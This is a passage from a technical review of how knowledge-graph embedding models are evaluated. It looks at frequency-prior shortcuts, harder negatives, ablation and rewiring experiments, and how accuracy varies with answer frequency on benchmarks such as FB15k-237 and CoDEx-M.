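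An entity with a score of zero almost never belongs in that position. On FB15k-237, the method ruled out about four million combinations of entity and position, 58.4% of the total, and only four of them occur in the dataset. One of the four is a test triple that lists the gender of the month of August as male. On ogbl-wikikg2, using only 2% of the entities as candidates, chosen in this way, gave accurate estimates of the full-ranking scores in about 20 seconds instead of 30 minutes. Speed is therefore a weak reason for using random candidates. The estimates still include any score that a default answer would get in a full ranking.

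### True-or-false tests

In triple classification, the model classifies individual triples as true or false. Researchers use validation data to choose a score threshold for each relation, and the model labels any triple that scores above it as true. With equal numbers of true and false triples, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Safavi and Koutra ran this test on CoDEx-M in 2020 with three kinds of false triples. They made the first kind by replacing the tail with a random entity, and the second by drawing the new tail according to how often each entity is a tail anywhere in the graph. The third kind was plausible false statements they had checked by hand, such as (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor) and (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO).

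| Model | Random tails | Frequency-matched tails | Plausible, hand-checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RESCAL | 97.7% | 92.1% | 81.8% |
| TransE | 98.6% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| ComplEx | 98.4% | 93.0% | 82.4% |
| ConvE | 97.9% | 93.4% | 82.6% |
| TuckER | 97.7% | 92.0% | 82.3% |

The frequency-matched tails are easier to reject than they sound because they match how often tails occur across all relations, not within the given relation, P(t|r). The United States may be a common tail overall, but a model can rule it out as someone's occupation from its type alone.

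To make the plausible triples, Safavi and Koutra took each model's ten highest-ranked tails for a query. They kept the tails that had the same type as the right answer and formed triples not in the graph, then labelled those triples by hand. TransE has the highest accuracy against random tails and the lowest against the plausible ones, so the choice of false triples affects how the models compare here too.

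A model that reaches about 80% accuracy against plausible false triples may still be relying on the prior. If the false tails in the invented relation are drawn from P(t|r), excluding each head's right answer, a predictor that knows only which five entities can be tails gets 50%. One that accepts A and rejects everything else gets about 82%. This second predictor succeeds because a head whose right answer is A can only have a rare tail as its plausible wrong answer. The problem matters less on CoDEx-M, which has few such skewed relations, than it would on FB15k-237.

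A more recent test found much lower accuracy. Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested four models on FB-CVT-REV, a large dataset from Freebase. To make a false triple from each true one, they replaced the right answer with the entity an embedding model ranked highest among those that shared a type with it and didn't form a triple in the dataset. Accuracy was 57% to 62% against these false triples and 80% to 95% against those where the replacement had the wrong type. They conclude that the models mainly learn which types fit together.

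Some of this weakness may come from the thresholds. RotatE has a Hits@1 of 0.78 on the same dataset, so it usually ranks the right answer above every wrong one, yet its accuracy against the same-type triples was 58% for heads and 62% for tails. Ranking compares candidates for one query, whereas the same threshold applies to every head of the relation. A model can order the answers for each film correctly and still have low accuracy if its scores are higher for some films than for others.

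### Ranking every pair

An ordinary query also reveals that an answer exists. Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, point out that nobody adding facts to a graph knows this. The usual test doesn't penalise a model for scoring nonsense such as (Ulm, born in, Einstein) highly, because the test contains no query about where Ulm was born.

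In their alternative, the model receives only the relation, as in (?, born in, ?), and ranks every pair of entities. They count 14,505 entities in FB15k-237, which gives about 210 million pairs for each relation. They remove the training and validation triples and count the test triples among the top 100 pairs. Hits@100 divides this count by the number of test triples for the relation, or by 100 if there are more than 100. The average over relations weights each relation by the same divisor, so relations with thousands of test triples can't dominate it.

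The rule that always answers "US dollar" does very badly here because it gives the same score to every head paired with the dollar, including cities and actors. After removing the 1,164 training facts, about 13,300 tied pairs remain, of which 146 are test facts. A random hundred of these pairs would contain about one test fact, even though the same rule gets 96.7% of the ordinary tail queries right.

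The table shows the results on FB15k-237. The RuleN system learns logical rules. The fourth column excludes pairs whose types don't fit the relation. The last column comes from a later repetition with better-trained models in Ruffinelli's (2023) dissertation, *Knowledge Graph Embeddings: Link Prediction and Beyond*.

| Model | MRR, ordinary queries | Hits@100, all pairs | Hits@100, right types only | Hits@100, all pairs, better training |
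| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistMult | 0.27 | 4.2% | 18.1% | 2.7% |
| TransE | 0.29 | 17.6% | 21.2% | not tested |
| ComplEx | 0.28 | 16.6% | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| RESCAL | 0.27 | 15.0% | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| RuleN | 0.26 | 15.8% | 15.8% | not tested |

DistMult looks as good as the other models on ordinary queries but does very badly in the pair ranking. Its scores are symmetric, so each correct pair gets the same score as its reverse, which is wrong. Excluding pairs with entities of the wrong type mostly fixes this, but even then no model gets above 22%. Type errors therefore explain most of DistMult's failure in the pair ranking, but much less of the other models' failure.

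Ruffinelli concludes that RuleN still far outperforms the retrained embedding models. This is wrong for FB15k-237, because the comparison repeats RuleN's scores from ordinary queries instead of using its pair-ranking score of 15.8%. The retrained ComplEx and RESCAL both score higher than that. RuleN keeps its lead on WN18, with 96.8% against 83.6% for ComplEx.

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the pair ranking on FB-CVT-REV, giving every relation equal weight. Between 8% and 17% of the top 100 pairs were test facts, although the same models had MRRs of 0.67 to 0.80 on ordinary queries.

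A model can score low on this test for reasons other than reliance on the prior. To find the films with a recorded budget, it has to distinguish films from other entities and predict which ones an editor has documented. A model that did both and always answered "dollar" would score well without having learned anything about any film's currency.

### True facts among the negatives

Many pairs that count as wrong may also be true, such as the dollar paired with an American film whose budget nobody has entered. Wang and colleagues checked this for the five most frequent relations in WN18 by adding the facts that follow from symmetry or transitivity. For hypernymy, the relation to a broader term, TransE's top 100 contained 5 test triples but 33 true ones. ComplEx had 99 by either count, so the correction raised TransE's score but did not change which model was better.

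Negatives sampled from P(t|r) are especially likely to be true facts that the graph is missing. Suppose that 60% of people speak English and the graph records two thirds of these cases. Then a third of the people without a recorded link to English do speak it. For a language that 3% of people speak, recorded at the same rate, the figure is about 1%. Sampling from the prior selects English far more often than the rarer language, and each time the sampled negative is actually true, a model loses credit for ranking it highly. Resampled scores may therefore make models that favour common answers look worse than they are.

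Missing facts seem to have a modest effect on scores in an ordinary full ranking. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues trained models on a random tenth of each of two large Freebase datasets and scored them twice, first filtering out only the correct answers in that tenth and then all those in the full dataset. The fuller filter raised MRR by 4% to 7%. The effect is probably larger when researchers take negatives from the top of a model's ranking, because a good model ranks true facts highly even when the graph lacks them. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues checked their same-type negatives only against the dataset, so some answers counted as errors in that test may be correct.

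Checking by hand reduces this risk. Two independent annotators agreed with Safavi and Koutra's labels on 89.5% of a sample of 100 candidates, and in 81% of the disagreements Safavi and Koutra had labelled the triple true. They labelled a triple false when an annotator considered it true in only about 2% of cases (calculated from these figures). Many recent tests don't include this check. *HyGRAIL* (2026), which looks for scientific hypotheses in knowledge graphs, uses unlinked pairs of entities of suitable types as negatives and warns that a missing link is not necessarily a false hypothesis.

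Hand-checking doesn't remove the bias that comes from using models to select the negatives. The plausible false triples in CoDEx-M are mistakes that at least one of the five tested models came close to making. A model that tends to make different mistakes would score higher on them, even if it had learned no more about the graph. Selecting the triples this way also accounts for part of their difficulty, so the drop from about 98% to 82% doesn't show how often the models would classify a typical plausible false triple as true.

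*Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) avoids this by replacing an entity with another of the same type and removing by hand any triple that the evidence still supports. Each test set has 500 true and 500 false triples, and the paper repeats the sampling three times for every benchmark. It cautions that accuracy on these sets doesn't estimate how common errors are in a real graph. Replacements based only on type should also be easier to reject than wrong answers the model itself scores highly, so this approach compares models more fairly but makes the test somewhat easier.

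## Altering the graph or the model to see what accuracy depends on

To find out what information a model uses, researchers remove one kind of information from the graph or the model and measure how much accuracy remains. Testing with harder wrong answers can't show this, though it can show that a model has learned less than its score suggests. Douglas and colleagues removed information in this way in 2021 with five embedding models on five graphs. Their results are easy to misread because a model that loses one source of information can often use another to reach the same answer.

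### Three sources of information

Douglas and colleagues distinguish three ways of learning to complete triples, and define each by the information it may use:

- Unstructured statistical learning uses only how often heads, relations and tails of various kinds occur together.
- Network learning uses the connections between entities but ignores the relation types. A model could, for instance, prefer tails that have a high degree or are only a few links away from the head.
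- Motif learning uses patterns among typed relations. If a person works in a place and the place has an official language, the person probably speaks that language.

In the definition of statistical learning, heads, relations and tails belong to hidden classes, and the probability of a triple is

P(h, r, t) = Σ P(h|a) P(r|b) P(t|c) P(a, b, c)

The sum runs over the head classes a, the relation classes b and the tail classes c. If all heads share one class while every relation and tail has its own, P(t|h, r) reduces to the frequency prior P(t|r). With more head classes, the model can use some information about the head, for example by having a different default currency for Japanese films.

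If every head had its own class, the formula could store any set of triples, including those that follow from connections or typed patterns, as Douglas and colleagues admit in a footnote. Their definition excludes the other two mechanisms only if there are far fewer classes than entities, and they found it surprisingly hard to make that limit precise. Statistical learning as they define it is therefore broader than the shortcut of ignoring the head.

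### Frozen and merged relations on ogbl-wikikg2

TransE can represent a typed pattern in its relation vectors. If following relation 1 and then relation 2 leads to the same entity as following relation 3, then **r₁** + **r₂** should be close to **r₃**. Douglas and colleagues froze the relation vectors at their random starting values and trained only the entity vectors, so that TransE could not learn patterns this way. In a separate experiment, they gave every link in the training and test sets the same label.

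| TransE on ogbl-wikikg2 | MRR, random candidates | Resampled MRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Frozen relation vectors | almost the same | 0.09 |
| One label for all relations | 0.36 | 0.06 |

With random candidates, neither change seems to matter much. With resampled MRR, which draws half of the wrong answers from P(t|r), freezing lowers the score by almost a third and merging the labels lowers it by more than half. Merging lowers both metrics by about 0.07, but that is a much larger share of the resampled score (0.13) than of the score with random candidates (0.43).

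A model can score highly against random candidates because few of them are the right type of entity. Without labels, a model can't identify which queries need a language as the answer, but it can still rank English above 500 random entities because English is a common tail and most of the others are obscure. Overall frequency helps much less when the wrong answers include other common languages.

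Freezing the relation vectors doesn't remove the frequency prior. Training can still move a relation's common tails close to the point where they score highly by default. The frozen vectors are also only about 0.02% of the model's vectors, because the graph has 535 relations and 2.5 million entities. A model that keeps its accuracy with frozen relation vectors may be using the prior, the graph's connections or both.

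Merging the labels removes both the prior and the typed patterns, since P(t|r) can't be calculated without knowing r. The fall from 0.43 to 0.36 therefore doesn't measure how much each of them contributed.

The information from the head and the relation also overlaps. On this test with random candidates, RE, the model that ignores the head, scores 0.42. Using the head without the relation gives 0.36, and using both gives only 0.43. Removing either one lowers the score little because the other can replace it, so a small drop doesn't mean that the model didn't use what was removed.

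The effect of merging relation types also depends on the model. PairRE's resampled MRR falls from 0.28 to 0.10, which eliminates its lead over the other models and shows that the lead depended on relation types. DistMult's resampled MRR rises from 0.11 to 0.14. Removing relation labels can't add information, so either DistMult used them poorly or a graph with one relation was easier for it to fit.

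### The smaller benchmarks

The table compares resampled MRRs for RE, which uses only the relation, with those of TransE and PairRE before and after merging. TransE's FB15k-237 value before merging is calculated from the published drop.

| Graph | RE | TransE, merged | TransE, unchanged | PairRE, merged | PairRE, unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN11 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
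| WN18 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| FB15k | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

On FB15k-237, RE scores higher than any of the five models does without relation types, so knowing only the relation is more useful on this graph than knowing only the connections. But with both kinds of information, TransE and PairRE score about twice as high as RE, so the prior can't account for all of their accuracy.

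On WN18, by contrast, merging the relations leaves most of the accuracy intact, although RE scores almost nothing. Most of WN18's test pairs already have a direct link in training, and a model can find the other end of such a link without using its type. The high accuracy after merging therefore suggests test leakage rather than a frequency prior.

Douglas and colleagues also added random links to each graph, up to twice the number of its training links. They propose giving such links new relation types, which would leave P(t|r) for the original relations unchanged while making the connections less informative. On FB15k-237, the largest amount of noise lowered MRR with random candidates from 0.49 to 0.46 for PairRE and from 0.50 to 0.21 for RotatE. Across the smaller graphs, they found that noise affected ComplEx and DistMult more than the other models, and take this as a sign that these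 two rely more on connections.

RotatE's result of 0.21 makes that reading less certain, because it is below the 0.30 that RE reached on the same graph without noise. If the added links had their own relation types, the frequencies that RE uses were still available to RotatE. In that case, the noise must have disrupted training more generally, and the drop can't be attributed to the loss of connections alone.

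### Planted rules and rising noise

Researchers know what there is to learn in a synthetic graph. Douglas and colleagues built one with 10,000 entities and 2,499 separate triangles. In each triangle, relation 1 leads from A to B, relation 2 from B to C, and relation 3 from A to C. They trained on 80% of the triangle links and tested on the rest. A test link is predictable only if the other two links in its triangle are in the training set, which happens 64% of the time (0.8²), so the best achievable MRR is about 0.64.

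They then added random links to make the pattern harder to find. The noisiest graph also has fewer triangles, and these are of two kinds. The last two columns show the length of **r₁** + **r₂** − **r₃** divided by the average length of a relation vector. This ratio is zero if TransE has learned the pattern perfectly and about 1.73 for three unrelated vectors of equal length.

| Random links per planted link | MRR, TransE | MRR, frozen relations | Pattern error, TransE | Pattern error, frozen relations |
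| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.45 |
| About 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.52 |
| About 3 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.78 |
| More than 20 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

TransE clearly learns the pattern when there is little noise. Douglas and colleagues say it learns the pattern quite well in all four graphs, but its errors of 0.73 and 0.95 on the two noisiest suggest it did so only partially.

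Without noise, the frozen model does almost as well as the trained one, although it can't represent the pattern. The test uses 500 random candidates, so the third entity of the triangle is among them only 5% of the time. A model that learned only which entities were connected would reach an MRR of about 0.63 (0.64 × [0.95 + 0.05 × 0.75]). With three random links for every planted one, connections predict the answer much less reliably, and training the relation vectors nearly doubles the MRR.

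In another experiment, the random links had their own fourth relation. The share of correct first guesses stayed near its maximum until there were about half as many random links as entities, then began to fall. At about that point, a large part of the graph merged into one connected component. TransE's relation vectors still fitted the triangle pattern closely, so the errors came from the entity vectors. A model can therefore learn a rule and still fail to apply it to particular entities.

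These graphs have no common tails, because the random links are spread evenly across the entities. They show that TransE can learn a typed pattern when there is no default answer to learn instead. A graph with both a planted rule and a dominant tail would test the shortcut better, because it would show which the model learns when either can reduce the loss.

### Random weights in a graph neural network

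Freezing weights has a similar limitation in other kinds of model. An R-GCN is a graph neural network that transforms neighbours' vectors differently for each relation. Degraeve, Vandewiele and colleagues (2022), in *R-GCN*, replaced the transformations and the initial entity vectors with random values and left them untrained. On FB15k-237, the random version had an MRR of 0.238, and the trained one 0.248.

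Degraeve and colleagues conclude that how the network passes information between neighbours matters more than the weights it learns. But they still trained the part that scores triples, a three-layer network followed by DistMult, and this part could learn the frequency prior. Their random vectors also started with 32,000 dimensions, compared with 500 in the trained model. They took the trained model's score from its original paper instead of running it again.

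Both scores are close to the 0.236 that Safavi and Koutra's frequency baseline reached on the same dataset. If the tests are comparable, the trained network gained only 0.012 over a table of counts, so randomising it could not have lowered its score much. The small difference between the two networks' scores doesn't show that random transformations capture what is needed to predict tails from heads. The networks could still differ from the baseline in which queries they answer correctly.

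The paper's results on node classification, the task of assigning entities to categories, are better evidence for its conclusion. Random networks scored higher than trained ones on four of the five larger datasets. However, node classification doesn't test whether link prediction depends on the prior.

### Rewiring the graph

Another approach keeps the prior and randomises which tail belongs to which head. In *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) applied the XSwap algorithm to biomedical networks. XSwap picks two links of the same type, such as a → b and c → d, and exchanges their tails to give a → d and c → b, if the swap is valid for that kind of network. After many swaps, every entity still has the same number of links of each type, so P(t|r) does not change.

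Zietz and colleagues define the edge prior of a link as the share of rewired networks that contain it. If every head has one tail, the edge prior is simply P(t|r), because each head receives a random draw from the relation's tails. When heads have several tails, it also depends on how many. They give an approximation that avoids the rewiring:

edge prior ≈ uv / √[(uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²]

Here u is the number of links of this type that the head has, v is the tail-relation count, and m is the total number of links of this type. For a film with one budget currency and a currency that accounts for 20 of 1,210 budgets, the formula gives 0.0168, close to the exact value of 0.0165. For the dollar, it gives 0.999, while the exact value is 0.962. The approximation works best for networks with many nodes and few links, which are very different from a relation in which one tail has almost all the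 links.

Zietz and colleagues tested the edge prior on 20 link types from Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph. They measured how often it scored a true pair higher than a false one, for which guessing gives 0.5. When they used the prior to reconstruct the same network it was computed from, it reached at least 0.95 on 17 of the 20 link types. When they removed 30% of the links and used the prior to predict them, it still exceeded 0.9 on 14. Part of this success probably comes from easy false pairs, since most pairs in a sparse network consist of entities with few links.

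The edge prior did much worse on a separate network of the same kind. Zietz and colleagues calculated it from protein interactions reported in the literature, where some proteins have been studied far more than others. It did no better than guessing at predicting interactions found by systematic experiments. For links between genes and the proteins that regulate them, it scored 0.59. This is direct evidence that a frequency prior can do well on links held out from the same dataset and fail when the frequencies change.

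Zietz and colleagues also used rewiring to test five simple scores for predicting links between proteins. The edge prior alone scored 0.797. The product of the two proteins' degrees, one of the five scores, did equally well on the original and rewired networks, as expected for a score that uses only degree. The other four did better on the original network, so they must capture something besides degree.

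These five scores are simple formulas, but the same comparison would work for an embedding model trained on a rewired graph and tested on the original test triples. The remaining accuracy could not come from learning which tail belongs to which head, but it could still come from information about the head's type, because each entity keeps its relations. A film, for example, would still have a director and a budget.

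Rewiring has little effect on very skewed relations. Because 96% of film budgets are in dollars, rewiring should leave the currency unchanged for at least 92% of films. A model trained on the rewired graph would do almost as well on such a relation, but only because there was little to learn about individual films.

### Removing facts about the head

A researcher can also remove a few facts about one entity instead of altering the whole graph. *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduces Kelpie, a tool that searches for the smallest set of training facts about a head entity that changes the model's answer when removed. Retraining the model for every candidate set would take too long, so Kelpie trains a new vector for the altered head and keeps everything else fixed.

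To check the results, Rossi and colleagues took 100 tail queries that each model had answered correctly, removed the facts Kelpie had identified, and retrained the model. The table shows how many of the 100 answers were still correct.

| Model | FB15k | WN18 | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransE | 51 | 8 | 46 | 8 | 26 |
| ComplEx | 15 | 9 | 41 | 2 | 4 |
| ConvE | 29 | 7 | 57 | 2 | 2 |

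Apart from TransE on FB15k, far more answers stay the same on FB15k-237 than on the other datasets. Rossi and colleagues attribute this to the artificially easy predictions they identified in their 2021 bias study. If a model predicts the dollar as the currency for every film, removing a film's other facts won't change the prediction. Kondylakis repeated the experiments and reported similar numbers in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*.

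A model's answer can also stay the same after facts are removed because other facts still support it. Kelpie removes at most four facts, while an entity in FB15k-237 appears in about 37 training triples on average. Removing the fact that the town of Penarth is in South Wales did not change the model's answer that it is in Wales. The answer changed only when two more facts, about the Welsh county and region the town belongs to, were also removed. Explanations for ComplEx on FB15k-237 averaged 3.83 facts, close to the limit, so a higher limit might have changed more answers.

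Kelpie can also copy facts from one head entity to others. For each of the 100 queries, Rossi and colleagues chose ten other entities for which the model gave a different answer and looked for facts that would make it give the original answer. For example, to make the model predict that other people were Indian, Kelpie copied facts about the actor Utpal Dutt's religion, his ethnicity and his having lived in Kolkata.

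On FB15k-237, this moved the original answer to first place in 38% of cases for ComplEx, 23% for ConvE and 13% for TransE. These models must therefore use information about the head for at least some queries. TransE's lower rate is harder to interpret because its overall accuracy is also lower.

### Choosing queries that need a particular ability

Behavioural tests leave the graph and the model unchanged and select queries that require a particular ability. Ben Rim, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) tested six models trained on FB15k-237 this way in *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*. ComplEx came second to last on the ordinary test set but did best on symmetric relations when neither direction of the fact was in the training set.

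Ben Rim and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned what type of entity a query asks for. They counted the first entity of the right type as correct, even if it was the wrong entity. By this measure, every model had an MRR of at least 0.6. The models did much worse at finding the right entity, especially when the answer was a person, because people make up 34% of the entities.

We would expect this from a model that relies on the prior, since the most common tails of a relation nearly always have the right type. But a model that uses the head weakly would show the same pattern. Ben Rim and colleagues suggested varying the frequency of entities and relations as a further test, but did not run it.

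### Swapping the head

Splitting a trained model's score into a head-independent part and a head-specific part yields two checks that take little compute. Both follow from the algebra, not from a published experiment.

A head swap replaces h in a query (h, r, ?) with another head of the same relation and measures how often the model's top answer stays the same. The rankings before and after the swap should both be unfiltered, because the filter depends on the head and could change the top answer by itself.

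A mean-head check replaces h with the average vector of the relation's training heads. This gives each relation one default ranking, and the check counts how many queries have the same top answer as that ranking. For every model whose score splits into a part that depends on the head and a part that does not, including TransE with Euclidean distance, the default ranking is the one given by the head-independent part. For ConvE, one would have to average the scores across heads instead of the head vectors.

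If the same answer is correct for both heads, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignores the head. In the invented relation from earlier, where tail A is correct for 80% of heads and four other tails for 5% each, two random heads share a correct tail 65% of the time (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²), so a perfect model would give the same answer after 65% of swaps. For film budgets, the figure would be at least 92%.

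The next table gives the expected results for four predictors on the invented relation. As in the earlier example, two of them have a clue about each head, which is right 70% of the time for one and 90% for the other. All four are assumed to answer A by default.

| Predictor | Same answer after a random swap | Same answer after a swap between heads with different right tails | Same answer as the mean head |
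| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prior alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The 70% clue and the prior | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The 90% clue and the prior | 54% | 5% | 73% |
| The right tail for every head | 65% | 0% | 80% |

Replacing a head with one that has a different correct tail is much more informative than replacing it at random. For example, a film with a budget in yen should replace one with a budget in dollars. Both facts should come from the test set, because a model may have memorised the tails of heads it saw in training. FB15k-237 has only five test films with a budget in a currency other than dollars, so the check would need to combine results from many relations.

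Even then, both checks miss evidence about the head that is too weak to change the top answer. In the earlier DistMult example, the dollar comes first for both films, but it outscores the yen by 5 for one film and by 1 for the other. Recording the difference in score, or the rank of the right answer, would reveal such evidence.

The head swap and the mean-head check need only a trained model and its test queries. On FB15k-237, the mean-head check requires 474 default rankings, one for each direction of the 237 relations. A head swap would also work on foundation models and language models, because it needs only their ranked answers. The mean-head check is harder to apply to foundation models, which have no stored entity vectors to average.

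## How accuracy and scores vary with the frequency of the answer

Sorting a trained model's predictions by how common the answer is requires no retraining or change to the graph. Some researchers have done this to compare a model's accuracy on test queries with common answers to its accuracy on those with rare answers. Others have looked at the scores a model gives to all candidates, right or wrong. Both groups have found strong effects of frequency, but the frequency prior is only one possible cause.

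### Accuracy and the tail-relation count

In the 2020 comparison by Rossi and colleagues, models tended to do better on a tail query when many other heads had the same tail for that relation, and worse when the head had many other tails. In *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023), Shomer, Jin and colleagues examined which kind of frequency matters most. They trained TuckER and ConvE on FB15k-237 and sorted the test queries by the degrees of the head and the tail. They also split each degree into incoming links, where the entity is the tail, and outgoing links, where it is the head.

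TuckER's MRR rose steeply with the number of incoming links to the tail and varied much less with the head's degree. ConvE showed a similar pattern. A tail's incoming links can come from the relation in the query or from other relations. If a city is the tail of 300 training triples, 40 of them for place of birth, then for a query about someone's place of birth it has a tail-relation count of 40 and 260 incoming links from other relations. The two numbers tend to rise together, because a city where many people were born is often one where many people lived and died.

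To separate the effects of the two kinds of links, Shomer and colleagues grouped queries with similar tail-relation counts and varied the number of other incoming links within each group. The MRR changed little within a group but a lot between groups. They show this in a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the other links' effect is uncertain. We would expect this pattern from a model that follows P(t|r), which depends only on links with the query's relation.

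The table shows the MRR after ordinary training for four ranges of the tail-relation count on FB15k-237, CoDEx-M and NELL-995. NELL-995 is a graph of facts that a program extracted from the web.

| Graph | Model | Count of 0 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 50 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k-237 | TuckER | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| CoDEx-M | TuckER | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
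| CoDEx-M | ConvE | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| NELL-995 | TuckER | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| NELL-995 | ConvE | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

On FB15k-237, TuckER's MRR is almost five times as high for tails with a count of at least 50 as for tails with a count of 1 to 9. On CoDEx-M it is almost eight times as high, even though far fewer relations there have a dominant answer and the frequency baseline does much worse. How steeply MRR rises with count is therefore a poor measure of how much a test set rewards default answers.

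The frequency baseline scores almost nothing on queries with a count of zero. TuckER still has an MRR of 0.10 on these queries in FB15k-237 and 0.37 in NELL-995, so it must be using something other than P(t|r). It may be using the head, or it may have learned from other relations what kind of entity fits. RE, the model that ignores the head, can also learn this from other relations.

### Two explanations for the same correlation

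Common answers also have more training data. A model could do better on them because it gives them higher scores by default or because it has learned their vectors more accurately.

In the invented relation from earlier, a predictor that uses the prior, alone or with a weak clue about the head, is more accurate on the common tail A than on the rare tails. A model with no default answer might also be more accurate on A, because it was trained on 16 times as many heads paired with A as with any other tail. Higher accuracy on the common answer therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the head.

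Some evidence suggests that common entities have better vectors. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) describes an analysis by Rossi and Matinata, who found that low-degree entities tend to lie very close together in the vector space, while high-degree entities are more isolated. Entities with nearly the same vectors are harder for a model to distinguish.

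Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, found a similar pattern when they trained a classifier to predict people's gender from their vectors. TransH, a variant of TransE, had learned the vectors from DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. The classifier was more accurate for people with more links, which suggests that their vectors contain more information, unless the gender balance also changes with the number of links.

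The control by Shomer and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Every triple with a given entity as its tail helps to fit the same tail vector, whatever the relation. If accuracy depended mainly on how well the model had learned that vector, triples from other relations should help too, but they made little difference. However, the model may still learn better which heads go with a tail under a particular relation, because a higher tail-relation count gives it more data for this as well as raising the prior.

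Comparing tails that have the same count but different shares of their relation's triples could help separate the two explanations. A tail with 20 triples has a prior of 50% if the relation has 40 triples, but 1% if it has 2,000. The frequency baseline would rank the first tail at or near the top, whereas up to 94 other tails could be more common than the second. If a model's accuracy depended on the number of triples that contain both the tail and the relation, it should be similar in both cases. The published results don't include this comparison, and it would be imperfect because larger relations also tend to have more plausible answers.

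### Adding training triples for rare answers

Another approach is to give rare answers more training data and see whether accuracy improves. Shomer and colleagues designed a method for this called KG-Mixup. It works on training triples whose tail-relation count is below a threshold, which they set at 5 for FB15k-237:

1. It trains the model once in the ordinary way to get a first set of vectors.
2. For each rare triple, it picks five other triples with the same tail.
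3. It takes a random weighted average of the two head vectors and of the two relation vectors, and keeps the tail's vector.
4. It trains the model again on the original triples and the mixtures.

The paper's example mixes the rare triple (Europe, has country, Germany) with (Belgium, borders, Germany). The model learns to answer Germany when given a mixture of the two heads and a mixture of the two relations. According to the paper's analysis, this is approximately the same as training on the rare triple again while drawing its head and relation vectors closer to those of other triples with the same tail.

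The next table compares KG-Mixup with two simpler methods for TuckER on FB15k-237. Over-sampling repeats rare triples, and re-weighting makes errors on them count more in the loss.

| Training | MRR, count of 0 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 50 or more | All queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.1041 | 0.1465 | 0.3849 | 0.7139 | 0.3519 |
| Over-sampling | 0.1225 | 0.1428 | 0.3679 | 0.7050 | 0.3477 |
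| Re-weighting | 0.1061 | 0.1440 | 0.3766 | 0.7228 | 0.3525 |
| KG-Mixup | 0.1183 | 0.1561 | 0.3945 | 0.7086 | 0.3583 |

KG-Mixup raises the MRR for queries with counts of 1 to 9 by about one point (0.01). The gap between these queries and those with counts of at least 50 shrinks from 56.7 to 55.3 points, or by less than 3% (calculated from the table). For ConvE, the gap shrinks by about 3%. The gains for counts of 1 to 9 were statistically significant for both models on all three graphs, so this small effect seems real.

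Some of the overall improvement comes from KG-Mixup's averaging of the model's weights over several points in training. With TuckER on FB15k-237, this averaging alone raised the overall MRR from 0.3519 to 0.3577 but lowered it for counts of 1 to 9. The improvement on rare answers came from the synthetic triples. On CoDEx-M, KG-Mixup lowered MRR for counts of 10 to 49 by 2.9 points with TuckER and 2.0 with ConvE.

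Re-weighting lowered ConvE's MRR on FB15k-237 by at least 2.3 points in every range of counts but by only 0.7 points overall. This is impossible if the ranges cover the same queries and runs as the overall score. The ranges may leave out some queries, such as those with a hidden head.

The small gain from KG-Mixup is only weak evidence that the prior, rather than a shortage of training data, is the main reason for low accuracy on rare answers. We might expect a larger gain if the shortage were the main reason, but mixtures of existing facts are a weak substitute for new ones. Over-sampling is an even weaker test because the repeated triples contain no new information about which heads go with a tail. It also leaves the tail rare, since increasing it from two triples to five in a relation with 1,000 triples only brings its share to about 0.5%.

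Adding links can even lower accuracy. The survey by Sardina and colleagues describes a 2024 experiment in which Dave, Christou and Shimizu added relations derived from an ontology, a formal description of a graph's types and relations, to FB15k-237. This raised the degree of at least some entities, but the accuracy of the six models generally fell. The researchers used the same training settings throughout, so part of the fall may be because those settings no longer suited the graph.

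KG-Mixup could also have improved accuracy by strengthening the default preference for rare tails. Testing this would require queries where those tails are wrong. A stronger default would raise Germany's rank for many unrelated heads, whereas learning more about Germany would raise it mainly for heads where Germany is the correct answer.

### Highly connected genes in Hetionet

In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) trained TransE on the whole of Hetionet, which has about 47,000 entities and 2.2 million links. They then used the model to score genes for association with each of the graph's 137 diseases, and compared each gene's score with its degree, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

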